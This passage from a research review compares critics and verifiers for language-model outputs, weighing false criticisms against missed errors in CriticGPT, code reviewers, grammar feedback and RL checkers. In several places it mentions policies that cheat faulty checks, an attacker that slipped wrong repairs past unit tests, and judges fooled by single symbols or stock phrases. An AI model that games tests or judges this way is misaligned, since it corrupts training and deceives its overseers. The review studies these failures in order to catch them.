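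*ReCrit* (2026) builds a similar distinction into reinforcement learning by treating a corrected answer and an abandoned right answer as different outcomes. In one example, a model has miscounted the signals that a cube-shaped molecule would produce in a carbon scan. The user only asks it to verify its reasoning. The model rechecks the molecule's symmetry, finds the faulty step and arrives at the right number, five. If the first answer had already been five, changing it would have been the failure the method is meant to prevent.

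### Filtering criticisms before anyone acts on them

Another way to limit the damage is to discard false criticisms before they reach the reviser. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, did this for critics of statistical models. They created a synthetic dataset in which the radon level in a house depended on the amount of uranium and the floor where the radon was measured. They added two columns with plausible names, county and soil, that had no effect on radon. The initial model used uranium but left out the floor, which was its one real fault.

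An ordinary language model, used as the critic, recommended generic extensions of the draft model. The reviser then often added every available column, including county and soil. The revised model contained the missing floor feature, but also two features it shouldn't have had. A critique could therefore repair a draft and damage it in the same step, which the formula can't represent because it counts a draft only as right or wrong.

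CriticAL requires statistical evidence for each criticism. The critic writes a short program that calculates a statistic, such as the difference in average radon between floors. The system then simulates many datasets from the model under review and counts how often their statistic is at least as large as the one in the real data. If this almost never happens, the model has failed to capture something in the data. The system demands stronger evidence when the critic proposes many statistics, since one of them might look unusual by chance.

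Five of the 20 criticisms passed this test. Four correctly identified the floor, and most of the resulting revisions made only that change. The fifth correctly observed that the model got the range of radon values wrong but didn't identify the cause, and the reviser again added features indiscriminately. A true criticism can evidently have the same effect as a false one if the reviser has to guess how to fix the problem.

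This filter applies only to work that can generate data to compare with reality, which rules out most essays and conversations. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote among critiques instead. Its reviser, Qwen3-8B, corrects grammatical errors in Chinese sentences. Precision and recall here describe the reviser's edits.

| Critic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 11.5% |
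| Qwen3-8B without special training | 20.4% | 8.4% |
| Trained critic, one critique | 47.6% | 42.2% |
| Trained critic, vote among four critiques | 54.8% | 40.0% |

The untrained critic lowered both the precision and the recall of the corrections, while the trained critic more than doubled precision and more than tripled recall. For the vote, the reviser produced one revision from each of four critiques, and the system kept only the edits that appeared in at least three revisions. Precision rose by 7.2 points and recall fell by 2.2, presumably because independent critiques are less likely to agree on an invented fault than on a real one. The vote would not filter out a fault that the critic invents every time. The method also generated more than six times as much text as a single correction without a critic.

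Chang and colleagues describe a case in which revision never settled on one wording. The critic correctly found that a sentence about technology and national security lacked a component. It then asked the reviser to replace a phrase meaning "a foundation for" with one meaning "a safeguard for", and in the next round asked to change it back. Both versions were acceptable, so each request was a false criticism, and a system without a limit on rounds would have kept revising forever.

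### People who review code with a critic

False criticisms can also mislead human annotators, whose verdicts then become training data. McAleese and colleagues studied this with CriticGPT, a critic they trained from a GPT-4-family model using RLHF.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" measured missed errors using code with known faults. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs were not too easy. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program and rated each one separately for missed and invented faults. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique caught the inserted bug than about anything else, so the study's evidence on missed errors is firmer than its evidence on false criticisms.

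A single critique from CriticGPT contained both a valid criticism and a dubious one. The program it reviewed was supposed to open files only inside a certain folder, and it checked whether each file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a user could get past this check by giving another folder a similar name. But it also warned that opening a file only for reading might create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", which was an exaggeration at best.

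The search procedure that trades precision against recall makes the critic quote several passages of code and comment on each. It generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward-model score, and chooses the critique with the highest total. The four bonus settings gave averages of two, three, four and five passages. McAleese and colleagues used the setting that averaged four for most of their results, but say they don't know which balance would be best for training. Finding out would require collecting data and training separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

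On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of contractors working alone 62.8 percent of the time, and preferred critiques by contractors with CriticGPT's help 60.4 percent of the time. The contractors working alone had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did, though they also invented far fewer bugs.

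Contractors assisted by CriticGPT started from the model's critique. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false criticisms. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer spurious claims. CriticGPT alone did not match this combination at any setting of its search procedure.

Better critiques don't necessarily lead to better labels. In one test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique, checked the answer, and 24 percent of the time found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered flawless ratings this much only 6 percent of the time. Part of this gap may come from selection, since people used critiques only on answers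 CriticGPT had flagged. Some raters may also have believed in faults that weren't there. In its announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about hallucinated bugs.

McAleese and colleagues tested whether a critic helped people label programs accurately, using competition programming problems. Contractors saw one program that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running them. An early critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the bugs were too hard for it to find, because getting a correct solution had taken many attempts per problem. The result doesn't show whether the later CriticGPT would have helped, but this is their only experiment that compares people's verdicts with a known right answer.

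### A code reviewer that stays quiet more often

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, however good it is at finding bugs. They accepted somewhat lower recall so that developers would trust the comments. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

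P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer would lose 60 minutes to a bug if nobody caught it, needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and wastes another 20 if the comment is a false alarm. The reviewer should comment if it is more than 37.5 percent sure. If the developer would lose only 15 minutes to the bug, the required confidence rises to 86 percent. A fault that would take up less than 10 minutes isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain, so true but trivial comments can do harm. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance an "opinionated guess" and let users adjust it.

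A better critic can improve both precision and recall. An earlier model that saw only the changed lines and a default prompt found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer read the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. Extra thinking time mostly reduced false alarms, because the reviewer already found a large share of the known serious bugs with little thinking time.

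By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments, and more than 80 percent of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written by itself in the cloud. Authors acted on 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on changes written by people.

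These figures measure whether developers accept the reviewer, as intended, but not how precise it is. An author may ignore a real bug or make a harmless change only to satisfy a comment. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer changes later needed repair, though they give no number. A precise reviewer also carries a risk, and they warn that teams might treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

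Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority for automatic checks during training. These checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive, because no developer has to read the false alarms. This fits the evidence that missed errors can teach a policy to cheat, but Trębacz and colleagues present it as a design principle and report no experiment comparing the two priorities. They also note that a model trained to satisfy such checks may become overly cautious or write in a stilted way.

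### False alarms and trust

The claim that people stop listening to a noisy critic has a longer history in research on alarms. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. They distinguish *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, leaving the system alone while the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance and misses only reliance.

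Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and two groups had alarms that were right in 60 percent of trials. One faulty alarm gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. Everyone with a faulty alarm knew which error to expect. In the table, d′ measures how well students told real failures from normal readings, where 0 means guessing.

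| Alarm | Detection (d′) | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students whose alarm gave false alarms detected failures less well and more slowly than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm missed failures performed about as well as those with no alarm. False alarms also reduced reliance. Even in trials when the alarm stayed silent, students who had received false alarms followed the target worse than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance.

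The students' responses to individual errors help explain the difference. They agreed with 35 percent of the false alarms but overlooked only 5 percent of the failures that the other alarm missed. A person who is still watching can catch a missed error, whereas in the revision formula nobody rechecks a draft that the critic has passed.

These conditions were extreme, with an alarm that sounded in 80 percent of normal trials or stayed silent in 80 percent of failures. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that the interruptions may have caused some of the harm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to remove both problems. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", so both kinds of error came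 with a visible cue, and every system made some errors of both kinds.

When 25 percent of the red cues were wrong, students gave no measurable weight to the green ones, although 90 percent of those were right. When 25 percent of the green cues were wrong, students trusted the red ones as much as before. The asymmetry in trust therefore persisted under fairer conditions, but students with unreliable red cues distinguished threats about as well as those with unreliable green cues. All the groups would have done better by simply following the cues.

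Later evidence is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate the effect in simulated baggage screening. People responded faster to real targets when their aid tended to miss than when it tended to raise false alarms, but false alarms did not generally harm accuracy or response times more than misses did. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less willing to heed a warning and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether they were reliable or not.

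All these experiments measure trust, attention and performance while an aid is running. They don't test whether anyone learns from it, so they support precision in a tool such as OpenAI's code reviewer but don't show which errors would make worse training data. Designers don't always choose precision, either. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, explain that designers of systems for finding underwater mines in sonar images accept extra false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a mine.

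### Grammar feedback for language learners

Research on grammar correction also favours precision, mostly because of users' trust. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, describe a competition that scored systems by this measure, where P is precision and R is recall:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (R + 0.25P)

In one example, a learner's sentence needs three corrections, and a system makes one of them and no other changes. Its precision is 1 and its recall is one third, so its F₀.₅ score is 0.71. A system that made all three corrections and six wrong ones would have a precision of one third and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.38. The previous year's competition had used F₁, which gives precision and recall equal weight, so both systems would have scored 0.50.

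Ng and colleagues justify the change by saying that users will accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are highly accurate, and that a wrong correction is worse than a missing one. They offer no experiment to support these claims or the choice of 0.5. The measure has nevertheless become standard, and Chang and colleagues still use it in 2026 for a critic they hope will help students learn.

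*Evaluating performance of grammatical error detection to maximize learning effect* (Nagata and Nakatani, 2010) measured learning in Japanese college students, who wrote up to ten essays in English over about three months. After each essay, a program highlighted possible mistakes in articles and in singular and plural nouns, and the students had 15 minutes to revise. They could use a dictionary and knew that the highlighting might be wrong. One group used a cautious version of the program, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of only 0.25. Another used a version that caught more errors but also made more false criticisms. A third group got marks from a native speaker instead, and a fourth got no feedback.

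Nagata and Nakatani counted errors in each first draft, before the student saw any feedback on it, so their figures reflect what students had learned from earlier essays. They fitted a curve to estimate how many essays it would take a student to halve an initial error rate of 32 percent.

| Feedback | Students | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 4 | 16 |
| Program favouring precision | 6 | 18 |
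| None | 5 | 29 |
| Program favouring recall | 7 | 47 |

The cautious program missed three-quarters of the errors and was almost as useful as a human tutor. Students without feedback improved faster than those whose program made many false criticisms. Nagata and Nakatani suggest that false criticisms confused or discouraged students, and that a few reliable marks encouraged students to look for similar mistakes themselves. The program's performance also declined as the students improved, as one would expect when real errors become rarer.

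The figures of 16 to 47 essays appear to be strong evidence that false criticisms can harm a learner more than missed errors, but they are all extrapolations, because no student wrote more than ten. Only 22 students completed enough essays to count, and with four to seven in each group, one or two unusually fast or slow learners could have changed the order of the groups.

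## How much does it matter that feedback says how to fix the fault?

The grammar program in Nagata and Nakatani's study marked suspect words but left students to work out the corrections. Other feedback gives less information, or much more. Possible feedback on Answer B from the first example illustrates this range. The answer subtracts correctly to get −661.119, then adds 740.756 and incorrectly gets 80.637.

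| Level | Criticism of answer B |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer is wrong. |
| Location | The mistake is in the addition. |
| Reason | The decimals are right, but the answer subtracts 661 from 740 incorrectly. |
| Fix | The addition should give 79.637. |

Anyone who can do arithmetic needs only the location of an arithmetic error to fix it. A captioning model that has misread a colour may need to be told the right one, because looking again could produce the same mistake. The levels of feedback also don't always build on each other. In a longer calculation, a critic could give the right final answer without locating the faulty step.

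### What a bare verdict can teach

A reward of 0 or 1 is only first-level feedback, yet training with it raised the accuracy of Egashira and colleagues' models from about 20 percent to about 90. It works because the policy finds the fix itself by sampling. A policy that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts, and training then makes that answer more likely. If the policy solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 1.6 percent. When every attempt fails, the problem provides no training signal under GRPO.

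*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far detailed feedback could shorten the search for a correct solution. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each, and only one sequence is right. A learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to try Sᴸ sequences. If a critique locates the first mistake, the learner can work out the steps one at a time, in at most S × L attempts. If the critique also supplies the right step, about L attempts are enough. With five steps and ten options at each, the three figures are 100,000, 50 and 5.

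By this estimate, knowing where the fault is saves far more attempts than knowing how to fix it. But these figures are worst cases for a learner with no idea which options are likely. A pretrained model already favours sensible steps, so it should need far fewer attempts at every level of feedback.

### Problems that a trained model always fails

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three models they had trained with ordinary GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems. They took the problems that each trained model failed in all four attempts and had the model revise its failed answers after one of three critiques. The first was "The generated solution is incorrect." The second added the correct final answer, and the third was a step-by-step assessment by GPT-4o. The last three columns show the share of these problems for which at least one revision was correct.

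| Model | Problems always failed | Verdict | Verdict and final answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

The bare verdict may have only prompted the model to try again. About 2 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's individual revisions succeeded after a bare verdict, and four independent attempts with a 2 percent chance each would solve about 8 percent of problems. The comparison had no condition in which the model tried again without a verdict.

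The second result is odder because the models' revisions almost never ended in the right answer, even though the critique contained it and a revision needed nothing else to count. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without an explanation gives little guidance. That explains why a model couldn't derive the answer, but not why it didn't copy it from the critique.

The step-by-step critiques were clearly better, even though GPT-4o produced a usable one for only 50 to 66 percent of the failed answers. It's hard to tell which part of them helped. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, about a sphere inside a cone, the critique goes through the solution in seven steps and finds a wrong equation. It then describes the correct method and gives the final answer. The success could come from locating the error, explaining why it's wrong, showing how to fix it, or all three.

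### Training on the repaired answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, Critique-GRPO, feeds such revisions back into training. The policy answers each problem several times. If every answer is wrong, it revises them using critiques, and the method adds a small number of revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. Seven first answers to one revision worked best. If only the revision is right, the group's average reward is 1/8, so the revision has an advantage of +0.875 and each first answer has −0.125. (Critique-GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

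The update trains the policy to produce the revised answer from the problem alone, without the critique. Many of the answer's words will be unlikely under the policy at first, so the method replaces each word's probability x with x/(x + 0.1) in the update. This raises 0.01 to about 0.09 but leaves 0.9 unchanged, which strengthens learning from unfamiliar steps.

The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Dr. GRPO, a variant that also skips the division, is the closest comparison.

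| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B corrected 48 percentage points more of its failed problems with step-by-step critiques than with verdicts alone, but after training, critiques raised its average benchmark score by only 2.5 points more than verdicts did. Revision affects only the problems where every first answer fails, and the model learns from ordinary rewards on the rest. The 2.5-point gap is also uncertain, because the average gives every benchmark equal weight and nearly three-quarters of the gap comes from five extra problems solved on two small tests, AMC23 and AIME24.

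More detail didn't always help. Critiques of about 2,079 tokens led to a slightly lower average (46.0 percent) than critiques of about 683 tokens. The critic didn't have to be a stronger model either, since Qwen3-8B reached 68.1 percent with its own critiques. But the critiques did have to be true. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, the policy's outputs became increasingly random and its performance fell.

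### Correct feedback that goes unused

*Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models, including large ones such as Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, resist correct outside feedback. The paper rules out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but has no definite explanation. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

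One cause may be that the failed attempt remains in the model's context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again. When the models wrote their single most likely output, they wrote the failed call on 19 percent of items, compared with 0 percent before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the transcript, and the content of the error message made little difference. Zhang and colleagues' models also had their failed answers in context while revising, so copying may partly explain why they did so badly with the final answer.

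Weaker models seem to need feedback more but use it less effectively. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how often models resolved a problem in a response with and without the user's comments. On naturalistic examples, comments raised the rate from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. Assuming the comments never made a case worse, they helped the large model resolve about 63 percent of the cases it couldn't resolve alone, but the small model only about 36 percent. Some of the harm that seems to come from unactionable feedback may therefore be due to the limited ability of the model receiving it.

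### How often do critiques lack a fix?

Cen and colleagues found that removing the fixes from critiques did less harm than adding false claims. They also counted how often critiques in other datasets lack a fix. In two OpenAI test sets, 47 percent of 1,728 critiques of summaries and 49 percent of 1,851 critiques of answers about a text included no fix. In MM-RLHF, a dataset of feedback on answers about videos, 58 percent of the 8,751 test samples had a critique, and 90 percent of those critiques included no fix. ChatGPT classified the critiques, and its accuracy was at least 95 percent in manual checks of about 200 critiques per dataset.

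A critique counted as including a fix if an editor could use it to improve the answer without going back to the source. Some critiques fail this test because they contain almost no information, like "The answer is incorrect" or "Green description error." Others are specific but still fail. One was a request to add the African Union's response to a summary of the world's reaction to remarks by Donald Trump. It fails because it doesn't include that response, though an editor with the article could quickly look it up. A request to correct the capital letter in "servIce" passes because the editor can make the change without the source.

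So 47 and 49 percent probably overestimate how much feedback is useless to a model that has the source text in its prompt. The video figure is harder to dismiss, because "The color of the pants is incorrect" rules out only one colour, and the model has to look for the right one in a clip it has already misread.

The counts also reflect the annotators' task. In the OpenAI and MM-RLHF projects, they only criticised the answers. Cen and colleagues' experts wrote critiques for a model to act on, so a missing fix would usually have been obvious at once.

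### Missing, harmful and useless fixes

A critique that does offer a fix can still offer a bad one. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, had four language models criticise answers point by point. GPT-4 then sorted each point into one of seven categories. One was for correct points, with a severity of 0. Human annotators set the severity of the others:

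| Defect in the criticism | Severity |
|---|---|
| Criticises sound content | 5 |
| Describes the fault wrongly | 4 |
| Suggests a fix that is unreasonable or introduces errors | 4 |
| Applies the wrong criterion | 2 |
| Misjudges how serious the fault is | 1 |
| Suggests a reasonable fix that doesn't help | 1 |

For answer B, "Change the subtraction to −651.119" would be a harmful fix because it makes a correct step wrong. "Put the addition on its own line" is reasonable but leaves the answer wrong. "The addition is wrong" includes no fix, and the scale has no category for that because every point of feedback had to include a suggestion. If a missing fix also carried a penalty of 1, an otherwise correct critic would do better to leave out any fix with more than a 25 percent chance of being harmful.

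These severities are judgments, not measurements of harm, and they also leave out missed errors. Lan and colleagues added up the severities of the points in a critique, so a critique that found nothing got a perfect score of 0. They used the totals to decide which of two critiques was better, then kept only the pairs where the better one also led to better revisions by four small models. On GPT-4's ten-point rating of critique quality, their critic scored 5.71 before reinforcement learning, 6.07 after training on the filtered pairs and 4.84 after training on the unfiltered ones.

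### Does asking for a fix invite invented faults?

Requiring a critic to propose a fix may lead it to report a fault that isn't there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with five language models and more than 700 pairs of correct and buggy programs. The first prompt required the models only to judge whether a program met its requirement. The second also required an explanation, and the third required an explanation and a fix for any program judged faulty. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent of correct programs with the first prompt and 73.2 percent with the third. Nearly half of the reasons the models gave for false rejections were broad claims of faulty logic, often without a failing example. Another 14 percent were requirements the models had made up.

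*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. Some of the difference came from the labels. The released tests for one benchmark defined their checks but never ran them, so some programs labelled correct were faulty. After an audit removed the programs with bad labels, the false-criticism rate was 10.6 percent for a verdict alone, 14.0 percent with an explanation and 16.0 percent with a fix as well. Counterexamples then exposed faults in 79 programs that had passed the audit. With those labels corrected too, the rate rose only from 3.7 percent for a verdict alone to 5.9 percent with an explanation and a fix.

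The risk of invented faults is therefore modest for these models, and asking for an explanation seems to add more to it than asking for a fix. Many of the apparently invented faults were real but not marked in the benchmark. The miss rate hardly changed, from 1.0 percent for a verdict alone to 0.8 percent for the full review.

In return, the developer gets usable repairs. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their fixes passed the tests 93.1 percent of the time, or 85.1 percent on the two strictest test suites. Fixes to sound programs were riskier. After programs that later proved faulty were excluded, 28.9 percent of these fixes failed the tests or didn't run, though with only 121 fixes the true share could be between 14 and 44 percent.

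Suppose a developer applied every fix to 100 programs, ten of them buggy. By Farrag's rates, the fixes would repair about nine programs and break one or two. If only one program in 100 were buggy, the fixes would still break one or two but repair at most one. Neither study trained a model on the reviews, so we don't know how far a few extra false criticisms would offset the value of the fixes in training.

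A fix also makes a criticism easier to check. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs the original program and the fixed one on the same inputs. If both behave identically, or the fix fails where the original works, the filter overturns the rejection. In Farrag's replication, it overturned 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct, but it also approved 11 buggy programs that the reviewers had rightly rejected. It let 82 other rejections stand because the two programs gave different outputs. Farrag compared those outputs with the written requirements, which supported the fix in 57 cases and the original program in two.

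## Which errors should a limited oversight budget remove first?

A criticism that comes with a fix is cheaper to check, because a reviewer can simply try the fix. Cost matters when a developer can afford to recheck only some of a critic's verdicts. Each check should go where it will prevent the most harm for its cost:

value of a check = (chance of finding an error × harm of that error) / cost of the check

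For the earlier critic with α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, a recheck has these chances of finding an error:

| | 100 of 1,000 flawed | 600 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a criticism is false | 90 of 170, or 53% | 40 of 520, or 7.7% |
| Chance that a pass hides an error | 20 of 830, or 2.4% | 120 of 480, or 25% |

When 100 outputs are flawed, a reviewer is about 22 times as likely to find an error by rechecking a criticism as by rechecking a pass. At equal cost, passes deserve the first check only if a missed error is more than 22 times as harmful as a false criticism. When 600 are flawed, passes come first unless a false criticism is more than three times as harmful as a missed error. The two chances are equal when the share of flawed outputs, f, satisfies:

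f / (1 − f) = √[α(1 − α) / (β(1 − β))]

For this critic, that happens at 43 percent, where either kind of check finds an error 14 percent of the time.

A reviewer should sometimes look first for the less harmful kind of error. In the earlier example of a model that revises drafts, each false criticism reduced the number of correct drafts by 0.5 on average, and each missed error reduced it by 0.3. With 600 flawed outputs, a criticism has a 0.077 chance of being false, and a pass has a 0.25 chance of being a missed error. Rechecking a criticism would therefore save 0.077 × 0.5 = 0.04 correct drafts on average, and rechecking a pass would save 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.08, so the reviewer should start with the passes.

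Differences in review time can reverse this. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to check a criticism, because it points to a particular claim, and ten minutes to search a passed output for a fault that may be anywhere. With 600 flawed outputs, the reviewer finds on average 0.38 false criticisms or 0.25 missed errors in ten minutes, and so should check criticisms first if the two errors are equally harmful. The reviewer may also miss the same subtle faults as the critic, which makes checking passed outputs even less productive.

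An estimate of an error's harm should count each time the error is repeated. A wrong label in a fixed dataset may affect only one example, but a faulty unit test can reward the same mistake thousands of times during reinforcement learning. If a check leads someone to fix the test, it also prevents all the later errors.

### Which way do real checkers err?

A developer who hasn't yet measured a checker's errors can make a first guess at their direction from the type of checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends mostly on what the checker tests and who built it.

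| Checker | Usual error | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Program that compares an answer with a key | Rejects right answers | Accepted only 35–58% of right answers to general science questions |
| Existing unit tests | Accept wrong programs | An automated attacker got a known-wrong repair past the tests on 28.5% of sampled software tasks |
| Tests written by a language model | Reject right programs | 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference repair |
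| Language model as judge | Accepts wrong answers | Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average miss rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o |
| Weak judge applying a science rubric | Accepts unmet criteria | Miss rate of 19.8%, false-criticism rate of 4.4% |

Some checkers make the opposite error from most others of their type. One answer-matching program accepted any answer that was off by one if the number in the key was 10,000 or more. The specialised reward model rejected 39.2 percent of right answers, whereas most model judges err by accepting wrong ones. Even a formal proof checker can miss an error, because it confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

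Some of these errors need no human checking. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of one configuration's failures on answers it should have handled. Changing a setting would take much less work than reviewing those rejections one by one.

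### Why old error rates mislead

Measurements on a fixed set of outputs go out of date as the policy changes. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve problems and to verify its own answers. When they froze the verifier while the policy kept learning, the verifier's error rate rose above 35 percent, but it fell when they trained both together. The policy solved 9.8 percent of problems on AIME25, a competition test, with the frozen verifier and 18.2 percent with the updated one.

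Gupta and Joshi describe a similar change in a weak judge that scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that the answers hadn't met grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi call such drift a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key, since most of the evidence comes from a verifier that had no key and was studied outside reinforcement learning. But even a checker with constant error rates makes a different mix of mistakes as the policy improves.

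A developer therefore needs regular random samples of both criticisms and passes from the current policy, and the sample of passes usually has to be larger. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, 200 criticisms would contain about 106 false ones, but 200 passes would contain only about five missed errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for five in 200 is 0.8 to 5.7 percent, so the point at which passes should be checked first could be anywhere from where a missed error does 9 times as much harm as a false criticism to where it does 65 times as much.

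### A second opinion on rejected answers

When most of a mathematics checker's errors are rejections of correct answers, a developer can recheck only the rejections. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were right, and a manual review of 200 such answers found that the models had misjudged only one. In one example, the checker rejected the answer "stopped" because the answer key was a full sentence explaining that a stopped clock is right more often than a slow one.

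The 38.5 percent is the chance that rechecking a rejection finds an error, which is the quantity the budget rule uses. The false-criticism rate α is a different quantity. Xu and colleagues generated about a million answers, and if nearly all of them were in the required format and the accepted ones were right, α was only about 10 percent. The policy was right so often that even this rate made more than a third of the rejections false.

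TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies on 5,000 problems, one with TinyV and one without. The table gives their final accuracies.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
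| MATH500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The average gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points, and each training step took about 6 percent longer. Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because rule-based checkers handle their answers badly. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for one policy and 1.6 for the other. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the checker had rejected right answers, so the gain on an ordinary mix of problems would probably be smaller. But they scored the other three tests with the rule-based checker, which could have hidden some of the improvement.

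Training with a version of TinyV that reasoned before giving its verdict led to similar accuracy but took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Gupta and Joshi report that another verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed test but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards.

TinyV can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse, so it removes false criticisms and may add missed errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study doesn't report TinyV's miss rate. Suppose it wrongly approved 5 percent of the wrong answers it saw. Per 100 rejections, it could remove up to 38 false criticisms and would add about three missed errors. That would be a good exchange if the new errors were random, but they could multiply if the policy could learn which wrong answers TinyV approves.

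### Repairing the tests behind missed errors

Missed errors are harder to find one at a time, but they often come from a few faulty tests. In an audit before training, Zhang needed only 4,000 programs from the untrained model to find gaps in the original tests for 77 of the 250 Python tasks. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs for those tasks failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1 percent for the other 173.

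Gupta and Joshi write that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the missed errors, but Zhang didn't repair any, so this is a projection. Some of the 18 may be on the list because the stricter tests were wrong, so a reviewer would have to examine both sets of tests.

Such clustering can change where the next check should go. In the example with 100 flawed outputs, suppose half of the 20 missed errors came from 7 percent of the passes, as in Zhang's data. A reviewer who checked only those passes would find errors in 17 percent of them, compared with 2.4 percent of all passes. Those passes should then be checked first if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a false criticism, whereas without clustering it would have to be more than 22 times as harmful.

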